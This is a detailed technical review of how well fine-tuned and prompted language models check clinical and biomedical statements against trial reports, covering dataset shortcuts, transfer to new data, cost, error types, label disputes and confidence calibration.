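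On NLI4CT, BERT-base was 60.6% accurate without the trial reports and 55.0% accurate with them. BioBERT, the best biomedical encoder, reached 63.8% with the reports, which is only 16 more correct statements out of 500 than BERT-base got without them. These 2023 models had learned very little about how to read a trial report. The same paper's "evidence-only" baseline can't show whether the labels are predictable from the reports alone, because its models were also given the statement. The labels probably aren't predictable that way, because the experts wrote both a true and a false statement about the same material.

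Kebdi and colleagues' fine-tuned Phi-4 got 79.2% right, far above the statement-only score, so it must use the reports more. But Phi-4 might score higher than BERT-base did from the statements alone, so it is unclear how much of the 79.2% comes from the shortcut.

The better test of whether a dataset is free of wording that gives away the label is whether a model that sees only the statements scores close to chance. A large drop in score when the evidence is removed doesn't prove it. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports a large drop and concludes that its statements contain no such wording, but SNLI also shows a large drop, from 89.4% to 61.6%, and contains plenty of it.

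Kumar found a shortcut in the evidence fields of SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 expert-written scientific claims. In the version Kumar used, every "not enough information" item has an empty evidence field, and all the fine-tuned models got a perfect F1 on that label. Their verdict is correct, because an empty field can't support or refute a claim, but one line of ordinary code could check for that.

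This shortcut accounts for the fine-tuned models' lead on SciFact. Mistral-7B had a macro-F1 of 88.4% and GPT-4o had 85.6%, a difference that was not significant in Kumar's test. Without the "not enough information" label, Mistral averages 82.6% and GPT-4o 87.3%. One of Kumar's examples is the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol", with no evidence attached. GPT-4o used its medical knowledge and answered "refuted", while Mistral answered "not enough information". Kumar attributes Mistral's answer to its having learned to attend to the evidence, but it may only have learned to give that answer when the evidence field is empty.

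Fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to word overlap but introduce errors on text with many negations. On NLI4CT's eligibility statements, Phi-4 prompted with two worked examples made more mistakes when the statement shared many words with the report. Fine-tuning reduced this effect. But in the 11 statements that only the fine-tuned version got wrong, the texts had an average of 5.45 negations, compared with 1.82 where both versions were right. Eleven statements is a small sample, but negations are common in lists of exclusion criteria.

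### When the data change

A shortcut stops working on data that don't contain it. Hospitals will use models on text that differs from the training data, so several teams have tested fine-tuned models on other datasets.

Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026), in *Bridging the Domain Divide*, did this with a different task, assigning each line of a clinical note to a section such as "allergies". They trained encoders on notes from MIMIC-III, the hospital records behind MedNLI, and tested them on 100 obstetric notes. The prompted models were not trained on either set.

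The table compares fine-tuned models on familiar and new data with a prompted model on the same new data. All scores are macro-F1, in percent.

| Study | Fine-tuned model | Trained on | Familiar data | New data | Prompted model on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Mistral-7B | SciFact | 88.4 | 44.4 (HealthVer) | GPT-4o, 53.2 |
| Kumar | Mistral-7B | HealthVer, 1,008 examples | 65.2 | 69.3 (SciFact) | GPT-4o, 85.6 |
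| *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* | Phi-4-mini-reasoning | NLI4CT | 72.9 | 65.7 (MedNLI) | GPT-4o-mini, 79.9 |
| *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* | Phi-4-mini-reasoning | NLI4CT | 72.9 | 62.6 (TREC) | GPT-4o-mini, 69.2 |
| Karacan and colleagues | BiomedBERT, with a layer that models the order of sections | MIMIC-III notes | 69 | 50 (obstetric notes) | Llama 3.3 70B, 67 |

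In every row, the prompted model did better on the new data, but it was also much larger, so the table doesn't prove that prompting itself transfers better.

Kumar's models trained on SciFact failed on HealthVer mainly because HealthVer's "not enough information" items, unlike SciFact's, contain evidence. BioLinkBERT's F1 on that label fell from 100% to 0.3%. Of the models trained on HealthVer and tested on SciFact, Mistral transferred well but Qwen2.5-3B fell from 53.6% to 37.9%, although Kumar reports that the models transferred well in this direction. The study has no scores for the small models before training, so some of the apparent transfer may be ability they already had.

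Models trained on NLI4CT kept only part of their gain on other datasets. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* tested them on 400 items from MedNLI and 400 from TREC, a set of invented patient descriptions that assessors had matched to real trials. LoRA improved 24 of the 32 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The average gain was under three points, compared with 8 to 12 on NLI4CT. The paper reports that no drop exceeded 0.03, but its results include a fall from 0.562 to 0.503. The best small model on MedNLI was an untuned Phi-4-mini-reasoning, at 69.0%.

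The prompted models chose from a shorter list of sections on the obstetric notes than on the MIMIC notes, which made their task easier. They also invented section names that weren't on the list, and the team used GPT-4o to map these to valid ones. Even without that correction, Llama 3.3 70B scored 58%, ahead of every trained encoder.

### Predicting outcomes that the text doesn't contain

Fine-tuning matters most when the answer isn't in the text. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the Lang1 models from scratch on web pages and 80 billion tokens of records from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. They tested them on five predictions, including whether a patient would return within 30 days, die in hospital or have an insurance claim denied.

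Lang1 got steadily better at answering reading questions with more training text. One of the reading tests was PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts that Jin and colleagues turned into a statement-checking test. On the hospital predictions, Lang1 stayed near or below chance until the team fine-tuned it on labelled outcomes. General instruction training didn't help.

AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above one who didn't, so guessing scores 50%. The fine-tuned Lang1, with one billion weights, averaged an AUROC of 85.2%, while DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion, averaged 72.5% zero-shot. DeepSeek R1 scored 94.2% on deaths in hospital but between 60.4% and 71.1% on the other four tasks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it had already learned the signs of a dying patient from published case reports.

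A discharge note can't establish that a patient will come back in three weeks, so a model has to learn from past patients which notes tend to precede a return. But when a person checks a statement against a trial report, the report contains all the trial-specific information they need. The Lang1 result is therefore a good reason to fine-tune for prediction but a weak reason to fine-tune for checking statements.

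Fine-tuning on a different hospital's data can work well if there is enough of it. In predicting readmissions at a Boston hospital, Lang1 scored only 1.2 points higher when trained on that hospital's own records than when trained on New York records. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.5 points higher with the New York records, probably because there were many more of them.

### Cost, privacy, upkeep and carbon

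The accuracy gap is often small enough that the choice depends on practical matters. The table lists the usual versions of each approach, with prices from early 2026.

| | Prompting a hosted model | Fine-tuning a small model and running it locally |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Enough to test the prompt | The same, plus about 1,000 or more training examples |
| Hardware | None | One graphics processor, for under an hour of training and then for use |
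| Price per 1,000 verdicts | $0.575 (GPT-5) or $1.30 (GPT-4o) | About $0.03 |
| Patient data | Go to an outside company | Stay in the hospital |
| Changes to the model | The provider can make them without notice | Only when the hospital retrains it |
| Carbon from training on NLI4CT | None for this task | 367 g (Qwen2.5-7B) or 697 g (Phi-4) of CO₂ equivalent |

Kumar, who calculated the prices, concludes that small fine-tuned models are strictly preferable on performance and cost, but the calculation includes $0.35 for training and nothing for the labels. NLI4CT took 260 hours for 2,400 statements, or 6.5 minutes each. At that rate, 1,008 examples would take about 109 hours, and the labels would cost about $5,500 if an expert's time costs $50 an hour (an assumption for illustration). The local model saves roughly 55 cents per 1,000 verdicts compared with GPT-5, so recovering the cost of the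 labels would take about ten million verdicts.

The calculation changes if the labels already exist, or if checking a ready-made statement takes less time than writing one. It also changes if the hosted model reasons at length, because providers charge for that text. A hospital could avoid the cost of labelling training data by using a model like Med-V1, which Jin and colleagues have released, though it would still need labelled examples to test the model.

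Privacy depends on where the model runs, and prompted models can run locally too. Karacan and colleagues chose open models for their study partly because a hospital can run them on its own machines. Removing names before sending notes to an outside company may not protect patients, since Jiang and colleagues warn that language models may be able to re-identify them. Checking a statement against public trial reports raises these concerns only if the statement describes a patient.

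A hospital using a hosted model can test one version in March and unknowingly use another in June. Regularly rerunning a fixed set of labelled pairs would catch a large change. A local model needs the same checks because medicine and record-keeping change even when the model doesn't. Jiang and colleagues tested Lang1 on notes from 2024, later than any it had trained on, to allow for such changes.

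Kebdi and colleagues calculate that worked examples cut carbon emissions by more than 98% compared with fine-tuning, but they compare training with a single run through the test set. Running Phi-4 on NLI4CT's 500 test statements emitted 13.4 grams, and training it emitted as much as producing about 26,000 verdicts. Over 100,000 verdicts, training would account for about a fifth of total emissions. Worked examples also make every prompt longer, which uses more energy.

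## Which statements do general models still misjudge?

A model's overall score doesn't show which statements it gets wrong, so two teams sorted the statements in the NLI4CT dataset by the reasoning they need. *Assessing the Difficulty of Inference Types in Natural Language Inference* (Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi, 2026) distinguished 17 types of inference and added 1,949 annotations to the dataset. The team prompted open models from the Flan-T5, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Numerical inferences lowered the scores of Flan-T5-XL and Mixtral, and logical inferences lowered those of three Qwen models. Flan-T5-XL and Mixtral are older than the Qwen models, and none of the five is a frontier model.

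The other study, *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, uses six broader types. One expert assigned them to the 500 test statements, and a statement can have several. The table gives the F1 scores of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model in the study, with three of the prompts tested.

| Type of inference | Test statements | Plain instruction | Chain of thought | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
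| One numerical comparison | 148 | 0.634 | 0.824 | 0.841 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 95 | 0.623 | 0.810 | 0.652 |
| Synonyms | 223 | 0.619 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| Clinical and trial terms | 131 | 0.634 | 0.788 | 0.751 |
| General knowledge | 84 | 0.643 | 0.772 | 0.778 |
| Evidence the report should contain | 121 | 0.618 | 0.809 | 0.805 |

### Numbers and arithmetic

Checking many numerical statements takes only one comparison. For example, a report might give a patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, as 28 mL/min, and the statement might say it is below 30.

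Multi-step arithmetic is harder. In one item, cohort 1 received 0.04 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight and cohort 2 received 0.01 mg. The statement is that all the patients in cohort 1 got higher doses than those in cohort 2. The expert compares a very light patient in cohort 1 (40 kg, so 1.6 mg) with a very heavy one in cohort 2 (150 kg, so 1.5 mg). The lighter patient still gets more, so the label is entailment.

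That label depends on the assumed weights. A 165 kg patient in cohort 2 would get 1.65 mg, and a strict reader could then reject the statement. A careless reader could get the right label just by seeing that 0.04 is more than 0.01, so items like this one don't reliably test arithmetic.

Multi-step arithmetic was the hardest of the six types when averaged over all the models and prompts, and LoRA fine-tuning helped least with it, adding 4.7 points. But the average comes mostly from models with under four billion weights. When GPT-4o-mini reasoned step by step, it scored 0.810 on these statements, its second-highest score, after simple comparisons. With 95 statements, the standard error is about four points, so its scores on the six types are too close to rank.

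With the self-critique prompt, the same model fell to 0.652 on multi-step arithmetic while scoring at least 0.75 on everything else. The study doesn't explain why, but the model may have rejected correct calculations when prompted to look for flaws in them.

### Negatives and exclusion criteria

A trial's exclusion list might include "not using effective contraception". The statement "Women must use effective contraception to join" follows from it, but a reader has to combine two negatives, one in the wording and one in the list's heading. If a model misses the heading, it will reverse the verdict.

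Statements about what a trial lacks are awkward to check for a different reason. No single line proves, for example, that a trial has no placebo arm, so Jullien and colleagues told the experts annotating NLI4CT to mark the whole section as evidence for such claims. A model has to read the whole section and, by the dataset's convention, assume that anything not mentioned is absent from the trial.

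Kebdi and colleagues found that the eligibility section was among the hardest for both their models, whichever method they used. Negation was one cause, as the previous section described for the 11 statements that Phi-4 got wrong only after fine-tuning. The texts for those statements were longer than average, which partly explains why they contained more negations. But they also had more negations per 100 words, about 1.9 compared with 1.0 in the texts where Phi-4 was right both before and after fine-tuning.

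Fine-tuning doesn't always cause this problem. On nine other eligibility comparisons, the fine-tuned Qwen model was right and the fine-tuned Phi-4 was wrong, and those texts averaged 4.3 negations. Qwen seems to have handled the negations better, though nine statements is a very small sample.

The team's statistics need some caution. The team tested six text features in six comparisons on NLI4CT, and eight of the 36 tests fell below the usual 0.05 threshold. Chance alone would produce about two, and five of the eight had p-values between 0.04 and 0.05. The negation result for Phi-4 is one of the firmer ones (p = 0.014). The results for the full test set also contain a copying error, since two rows of averages are identical for Qwen and Phi-4 even though they describe different numbers of statements.

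### Long evidence, shared words and two trials at once

On the patient-matching dataset NLI4PR, Kebdi and colleagues found that the length of the eligibility criteria affected prompted and fine-tuned models in opposite ways. When Phi-4's prompt included worked examples and a profile in the patient's own words, the criteria averaged 272 words in the cases it got wrong and 237 in the others. After fine-tuning, they averaged 207 words in the errors and 254 in the rest. The team suggests that fine-tuned models need detailed criteria to apply what they learned in training.

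However, the two groups of errors were selected differently. The team counted only the 199 cases that the fine-tuned model got wrong with all three prompts, but all 497 errors that the model with worked examples made with a single prompt. Short criteria may be common among the 199 persistent errors simply because they leave the most to the judgement of whoever assigned the label.

Shared vocabulary misled the prompted Phi-4 more than it misled Qwen. With worked examples in the prompt, Qwen was right and Phi-4 wrong on ten eligibility statements. On average, 55% of the words in those ten statements also appeared in the report, compared with 38% for statements both models judged correctly. A statement that repeats the report's words looks supported, which is dangerous with exclusion criteria because "patients with heart failure can join" shares nearly all its words with a rule that keeps them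 out. Before any fine-tuning, Phi-4 also leaned towards "entailment" overall, while Qwen leaned towards "contradiction".

To check a statement that compares two trials, a model must read a second section and keep two sets of patients separate. In the example from the first section of the report, three of eight patients had liver damage. Suppose a second trial reports it in five of 100. "Liver damage was more common in the second trial" is true if it refers to the number of cases but false if it refers to the rate, which is 37.5% in the first trial and 5% in the second. A clinician would nearly always want the rate. A model that compares the first two numbers it finds, three and five, will wrongly judge the statement true.

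Choosing the examples differently didn't help much here. Kebdi and colleagues tried three ways of picking them, and all three followed the same pattern across one-trial and two-trial statements. Aguiar and colleagues report that performance also depends on how many types of inference a statement combines. They add that MMed-Llama-3, a medical version of Llama 3, had trouble with the structure of trial reports. This difficulty matters most when a statement concerns two reports.

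### Words with a special meaning in trials

In one item from *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, the evidence is that vomiting was controlled, and the statement is that a patient vomited once and received ondansetron, an anti-sickness drug. The label is contradiction because the paper uses a trial definition in which "controlled" means no vomiting and no rescue medication. Most people would use the word less strictly and call this patient's vomiting controlled.

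A trial that defined control as no more than two episodes would require the opposite verdict. The definition is usually in the protocol or another section of the report, but NLI4CT gives the model only one section. A model can use medical knowledge to work out what "control" usually means, but not how this trial defined it. A person can look up the definition, and a developer could include it with the evidence given to the model.

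Models have less trouble with synonyms. For example, one criterion requires that earlier treatment with "Cis/Gem" didn't control the disease, and the statement is that participants must have failed platinum therapy. Cisplatin is a platinum drug, so the correct label is entailment. GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.71 and 0.80 on such statements with every prompt that asked for reasoning.

### Causal claims and the knowledge-reasoning study

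In another item, the statement is that silver sulfadiazine, an antibacterial cream, speeds up wound healing. The evidence is a trial in which 8 of 20 wounds (40%) had healed completely 14 days after treatment. The trial had no comparison group, so the wounds might have healed just as fast without the cream. Jullien and colleagues print two answers, one of "neutral" because of the missing comparison and one of "entailment" based on the 40%.

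The item comes from their 2025 benchmark, the basis of *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*. It has four families of ten items each:

- *Causal attribution* tests whether a model separates "patients improved" from "the drug worked", as in the wound item.
- *Compositional grounding* tests whether the drug, dose, schedule and patient fit together, as with the patient whose kidneys were too weak for her dose of metformin.
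- *Epistemic verification* sets test results against a clinician's opinion. A woman has fever, flank pain, painful urination and E. coli in her urine, but her doctor blames a pulled muscle. The right verdict on "The patient has a UTI" (a urinary tract infection) is entailment.
- *Risk state abstraction* requires weighing how serious an event is as well as how often it happens. In one trial 20 of 70 patients had pain at the injection site and three had heart attacks. The statement that the pain posed the highest risk is a contradiction.

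The team tested OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and the small Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered every item ten times with a plain prompt and ten times with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning.

Each item also had two probes to test whether errors came from missing knowledge. One was a correct explanation, for example that this dose of metformin is unsafe because the patient's kidneys are failing, and the other was a false version of it. The model had to label each true or false.

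| Family | Average accuracy | Best result | Average on the probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 46% | 77% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 93% |
| Compositional grounding | 5% | 19% (DeepSeek R1) | 96% |
| Epistemic verification | 24% | 33% (Llama 3.2 3B) | 93% |
| Risk state abstraction | 9% | 27% (Llama 3.2 3B) | 86% |

In the abstract, the averages are 92% on the probes and 25% on the inferences, but the inference results in the study average 21%. Step-by-step reasoning added only three points. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the medical facts but can't combine them, and that making models larger won't fix this.

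The low scores are odd because random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. Across 400 answers on drug doses and risk, o3 never gave the expected label. Guessing would have produced it sometimes, so o3 must have been giving other labels systematically. Llama 3.2 3B, which did worst on the probes, scored best on two of the families, but only about as well as guessing. Repeated confident errors of this kind matter for the next section, but they could also mean that the expected labels are wrong.

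### Are the benchmark's labels right?

The correct label for a causal claim depends on which part of the paper one follows. When a trial has no comparison group, the benchmark's template labels the claim "contradiction", but the paper's definition makes it "neutral". The discussion of the results also treats "neutral" as correct, with praise for the answer that declined to judge the wound item.

Jullien and colleagues don't state which label they used for scoring. A model that always gave the logically correct answer would have scored zero if they followed the template and 100% if they followed their own discussion. Gemini's 77% could therefore mean that it was usually right or usually wrong in the way the template expected.

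The drug-dose items have a milder version of the problem. The statement that metformin will lower the blood sugar of the patient with failing kidneys is probably true, and the evidence doesn't describe any outcome, so "neutral" is defensible. The paper treats that answer as a failure to notice the danger.

Read literally, the definition also fails for overdoses. It considers only clinically plausible situations that follow the protocol. If no such situation allows a contraindicated dose, then evidence describing that dose is never true, so it logically entails and contradicts every statement.

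Two of the benchmark's families also apply opposite standards to missing tests. In a risk item, a woman has a mild fever and pain near one kidney, and the statement is that pneumonia is ruled out. The label is contradiction, because nobody can exclude pneumonia without a scan or further examination. In an item from the later, enlarged version of the benchmark, a man has chest discomfort after meals and a normal endoscopy, and his doctor diagnoses a heart attack without any heart test. The label for "The patient has myocardial infarction" is also contradiction, but by the standard of the pneumonia item, the evidence leaves the diagnosis open because no heart test has excluded it.

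Other labels are sound. According to one statement in the enlarged set, an elderly patient with leukaemia who gets fludarabine, a chemotherapy drug, at 120 mg/m² a day for 14 days will go into remission and live longer. The standard course is 25 mg/m² a day for five days, so the total dose is more than 13 times too high. The statement is false in any realistic situation, but DeepSeek R1 accepted it when it reasoned freely, on the grounds that the drug treats this kind of leukaemia.

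An expert in language inference, a doctor and a physician associate independently labelled 50 items from the enlarged set and agreed very closely with each other (Fleiss' kappa 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). This figure does not measure how often they agreed with the template.

The 92% on the probes and the 25% on the main task are also hard to compare directly. Guessing would score 50% on the probes, which have two possible answers, and each probe spells out the reasoning that the model has to find for itself in the main task. The probe prompt also tells the model to use established medical knowledge, while the main prompt asks only for the relationship between statement and premise and lists three labels without defining them. A model that took the main prompt to mean "use only the text" would answer "neutral" to many of the drug-dose items.

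### Writing the rules into the prompt

Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, then tested a remedy, which they call CARENLI, on 200 items, 50 from each family. It runs a model through four steps:

1. A router decides which of the four families the item belongs to.
2. A solver applies written rules for that family and gives a label with its reasoning.
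3. A verifier checks the facts and the reasoning.
4. A refiner corrects the answer if the verifier objects.

Average accuracy across GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek R1 rose from about 23% with a plain prompt to about 57%. Nearly all of the gain came from the solver's rules. For example, the rules for risk state that a rare but catastrophic harm can outweigh a common but minor one, and that "unlikely" doesn't mean "ruled out". GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the risk items rose from 11% to 86%. The verifier and refiner together added less than one point, and they lowered GPT-5.1's score on the items about clinicians' opinions from 54% to 38%.

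DeepSeek R1 got 86% of the drug-dose items right when the router picked the correct family and none when it picked another. When the team told R1 the family, it reached 94%, compared with 16% under a plain prompt. R1's weights were the same in all these runs, so the earlier failure can't have come from an inability to combine a drug, a dose and a patient. This undercuts the earlier paper's claim of a fundamental limit, at least for R1.

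Some of the 34-point gain may come from learning the benchmark's labelling conventions rather than from better reasoning. The same team wrote the benchmark and the rules, so the rules convey those conventions, much as training data did for the fine-tuned models on CIViC-Fact. The items also come from templates, and the team warns that real notes and protocols are messier.

The causal items show how much the labeling conventions matter. The solver's prompt instructs the model to answer "neutral" when there is no comparison group, while the paper's appendix describes unsupported causal claims as contradictions. With the family supplied, all four models scored between 45% and 52% on these items. Models that followed the prompt should have scored far higher if every item lacked a comparison group and "neutral" were always correct, and close to zero if "contradiction" were always correct. Scores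 near half would make sense if the set mixes the two labels, although the models may also have followed the prompt unevenly.

### What newer models have fixed

The next table shows results, in percent, for three OpenAI models of different ages on the four families. GPT-4o answered the original ten items per family and the other two answered the enlarged set, so small differences between GPT-4o and the others mean little.

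| Family | GPT-4o, plain prompt | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-5.1, plain prompt | GPT-4.1 with CARENLI | GPT-5.1 with CARENLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 32 | 26.0 | 31.2 | 55.0 | 45.5 |
| Drug, dose and patient | 2 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 59.5 | 0.4 |
| Evidence against opinion | 23 | 26.4 | 18.0 | 82.9 | 38.0 |
| Frequency against severity | 3 | 90.2 | 49.1 | 95.9 | 92.0 |

Weighing severity against frequency is no longer a general weakness. GPT-4.1 did it correctly nine times in ten without special instructions, and GPT-5.1 did so as often when given the rules. Short calculations are probably no longer a general weakness either. GPT-4o-mini could already do them in 2025 when allowed to reason first, and frontier models have since become much better at mathematics.

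GPT-5.1's near-zero score on drug doses is harder to interpret. It almost never gave the expected label in four runs through the 50 items, even when told which family they belonged to. Lack of knowledge is an unlikely reason, because the older GPT-4o got at least 99% of the probes on this subject right. GPT-5.1 may be reading the task strictly and answering "neutral" because the evidence reports no outcome, or it may be accepting the promised benefits, as DeepSeek R1 did with fludarabine. The first would be harmless caution and the second could hurt a patient, but the paper reports only accuracy, which doesn't distinguish them.

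Deference to a clinician's opinion has lasted longer. With a plain prompt, none of the four models in the CARENLI study scored above 36% on these items. The rules rank laboratory results above a doctor's interpretation and raised GPT-4.1's score to 83%, so a hospital can reduce this problem by writing such a ranking into its prompt. A few items, like the one about the heart attack, probably have questionable labels, but the one about the woman with E. coli in her urine does not.

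The studies of negation and long lists of criteria tested open models, all with 14 billion weights or fewer except Mixtral, so they can't show whether frontier models still misjudge statements with a double negative.

In 2026, general models still have trouble telling "false" from "not shown." On the English items in HealMed, the newest proprietary models scored at least 11 points lower on BioNLI, which has no label for claims the evidence leaves open, than on MedNLI, which has one. Some of the gap reflects harder texts, but BioNLI also counts a model as wrong when it declines to call an untested claim false, which is the answer a clinician would want.

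## Can a model show which of its verdicts are likely to be wrong?

A hospital could live with a model that gets one verdict in five wrong if the model flagged the doubtful ones, because staff could check those and accept the rest. Published tests suggest that flags of this kind help somewhat, but that many errors come with no warning. Developers have four signals to work with:

- Label probabilities come directly from an encoder, and developers can often read them from a generative model's scores for the next token. For the vitamin D statement discussed earlier, they were 0.17, 0.77 and 0.06. The margin, which is the highest minus the second highest, is 0.60. The entropy, −Σ p log p, is 0.67, where 0 means certainty and 1.10 means three equally likely labels. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, calculated both for encoders that check biomedical claims.
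- Stated confidence is a number or grade that the model writes because the prompt asks for it.
- Agreement over repeated runs is the share of runs that give the most common verdict on the same item.
- Agreement between models is the share of models that give the same verdict.

A label's probability is a less reliable guide to whether the verdict is correct when a generative model writes out its reasoning first. The label usually gets a probability near 1 because it follows from the written reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is sound.

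### Calibration and selective answering

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A developer sorts the verdicts into bands by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

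Here n_b is the number of verdicts in band b and N is the total. The table shows results for an invented model that gets 78 of 100 verdicts right.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Gap | Share answered at this confidence or above | Error rate on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 0.00 | 40% | 5.0% |
| 0.85 | 30 | 24 | 0.05 | 70% | 11.4% |
| 0.70 | 20 | 12 | 0.10 | 90% | 17.8% |
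| 0.50 | 10 | 4 | 0.10 | 100% | 22.0% |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.045. The last two columns show the trade-off in selective answering, where the system withholds its least confident verdicts. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) calls the share answered "coverage" and the error rate on those answers "selective risk". If the hospital accepted only the top band, 5% of the accepted verdicts would be wrong, but staff would have to judge the other 60 items.

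A well-calibrated model can still fail to show which of its verdicts are likely to be wrong. If the invented model gave every verdict a confidence of 0.78, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use that number to pick out the errors. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in tests of Llama 3.1 8B on general trivia questions. One method of rescaling the model's confidence cut the ECE from 0.046 to 0.013, but the AUROC, here the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, fell from 0.532 to 0.495, no better than chance. When the model stated its confidence in words after reasoning, the AUROC was 0.564 and the ECE 0.113, so its confidence was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones but less well calibrated.

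These figures come from a small model answering non-medical questions, so they may not apply to a frontier model reading a trial report. But the two measures can diverge for any model, which is a good reason to ask a vendor for the error rate at a given coverage. *Trust but Verify* (2026) also treats this as the quantity that matters.

### Confidence scores on medical claims

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested selective answering on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts. A language model broke each question into conditions, and a separate encoder, trained on general language inference, scored every condition against every sentence of the abstract. The system's confidence was the largest gap, among the critical conditions, between the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score.

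One paper reports that withholding low-confidence answers substantially reduces error, but its PubMedQA results don't show this at the coverage levels it lists. When the system answered every question, the error rate ranged from 44% with Flan-T5 to 65% with GPT-5.2. When it withheld the least confident 20% of answers, the error rate was slightly higher with all six language models (46.3% with Flan-T5 and 65.6% with GPT-5.2). Any substantial reduction must come from withholding far more answers.

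The design of the score may be part of the problem. If an abstract does not address a question, the entailment and contradiction scores are both low and the gap between them is near zero. "Maybe" is then the right answer, but the system ranks it among its least reliable verdicts.

On SciFact, the set of scientific claims, withholding 20% of verdicts cut the error rate from about 60% to 51%, but these results are hard to use. With the evidence check switched off, the system always gave its default answer, "not enough information", and scored 100%. That could only happen if this was the correct label for every test item, so the SciFact scores measure only how often the system gave that answer.

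Deka and Singh tested models on a larger set of 1,752 claims from five sources. They calculated margins, entropy and disagreement between models but didn't use them to choose which verdicts to withhold. Their results do show how irrelevant evidence can affect a model's probabilities. Nine encoders had an average macro-F1 of 0.547 when given only the claim, 0.692 when also given the datasets' own evidence, and 0.386 when given abstracts retrieved automatically from PubMed. On average, the retrieved abstracts lowered the probability assigned to the correct label. A hospital that relies on label probabilities therefore needs a separate check that the evidence is relevant to the statement.

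The most useful signal in that study was the source of the claim, which is information from outside the models. Retrieval helped on claims from PubMedQA and SciFact, and hurt on public-health claims from the news. Using retrieval only for the sources where it helped raised the encoders' average to 0.567. Deka and Singh picked those sources using the test data, so a real system would probably gain less.

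*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tests models on medical multiple-choice questions. Neither larger models nor instruction tuning consistently improved abstention, and step-by-step reasoning sometimes raised a model's uncertainty without making its abstentions safer. Giving models the option to abstain changed their uncertainty much more than removing key details from the question did. That is worrying because a doctor would become less sure mainly because of the missing details.

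### Can models grade the strength of evidence?

A reader may want to know whether the evidence supports a statement and how strong that evidence is. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, to grade the support for clinical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. The median model was right 22.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Six of the 22 gave no usable grades.

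He also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations as the model read the same claims. For the median model, the classifier was right 47% of the time. He concludes that the models carry information about the strength of evidence that they don't express, and that an outside tool could use it to flag weakly supported claims.

The case for hidden knowledge is weaker than it looks, because the signal in the activations seems to come mostly from the vocabulary of each source. Always answering "low" would be right for 1,501 of the 3,093 graded test claims (48.5%), slightly more often than the activation classifier. That classifier did rank claims better than chance (an AUROC of 0.718), so the activations contain some information. But a classifier that only counted words and fragments of words in the claims reached 0.789, and adding the activations to it didn't help for any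 model. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the activation classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, its performance fell to about chance.

The models' poor stated grades can also be explained by missing information. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of trial reports, where the grade depended on how a trial's risk-of-bias score ranked within that collection. The models saw only a one-sentence claim, from which even an expert couldn't have worked out the ranking. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a model would grade evidence it could read. But a model will readily supply a grade when it has no basis for one, so a hospital shouldn't treat a stated grade as informative unless it has tested such grades itself.

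### Asking again, and asking another model

In the knowledge-reasoning study from the previous section, Jullien and colleagues also measured how often the ten runs on an item agreed. On average, 87% of the runs gave the same label, even though most of the answers were scored wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about half would have agreed.

Higher consistency didn't mean higher accuracy across the four kinds of item either. The models were most accurate but least consistent (84%) on causal claims, and most consistent (90%) on items about a clinician's opinion, which they usually got wrong. Some of the expected labels are doubtful, so some of those consistent answers may have been right. Consistency can't show which ones, because it means only that a model reads a question the same way each time.

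Kebdi and colleagues ran each system three times on NLI4CT, and their results show that repeated runs catch some errors. NLI4CT has only two labels, so when the three runs disagree, one or two of them must be wrong. Together with the published accuracies, this limits how many unanimous verdicts can be wrong.

The team's counts also allow an exact comparison between systems, using each system's majority verdict over the three runs. The table shows both calculations, which assume that every answer was a valid label.

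| What had to agree | Share of statements where it did | Error rate on all statements | Error rate where verdicts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs of Phi-4 with two examples | 89.6% | 22.7% | 18–21% |
| Three runs of fine-tuned Phi-4 | 82.0% | 20.8% | 11–18% |
| Three runs of Qwen2.5-7B with two examples | 91.2% | 28.7% | 25–28% |
| Three runs of fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 85.8% | 23.9% | 17–22% |
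| Phi-4 with two examples and fine-tuned Phi-4 | 80.2% | 20.0% (fine-tuned) | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned Phi-4 and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 78.4% | 20.0% (Phi-4) | 14.3% |

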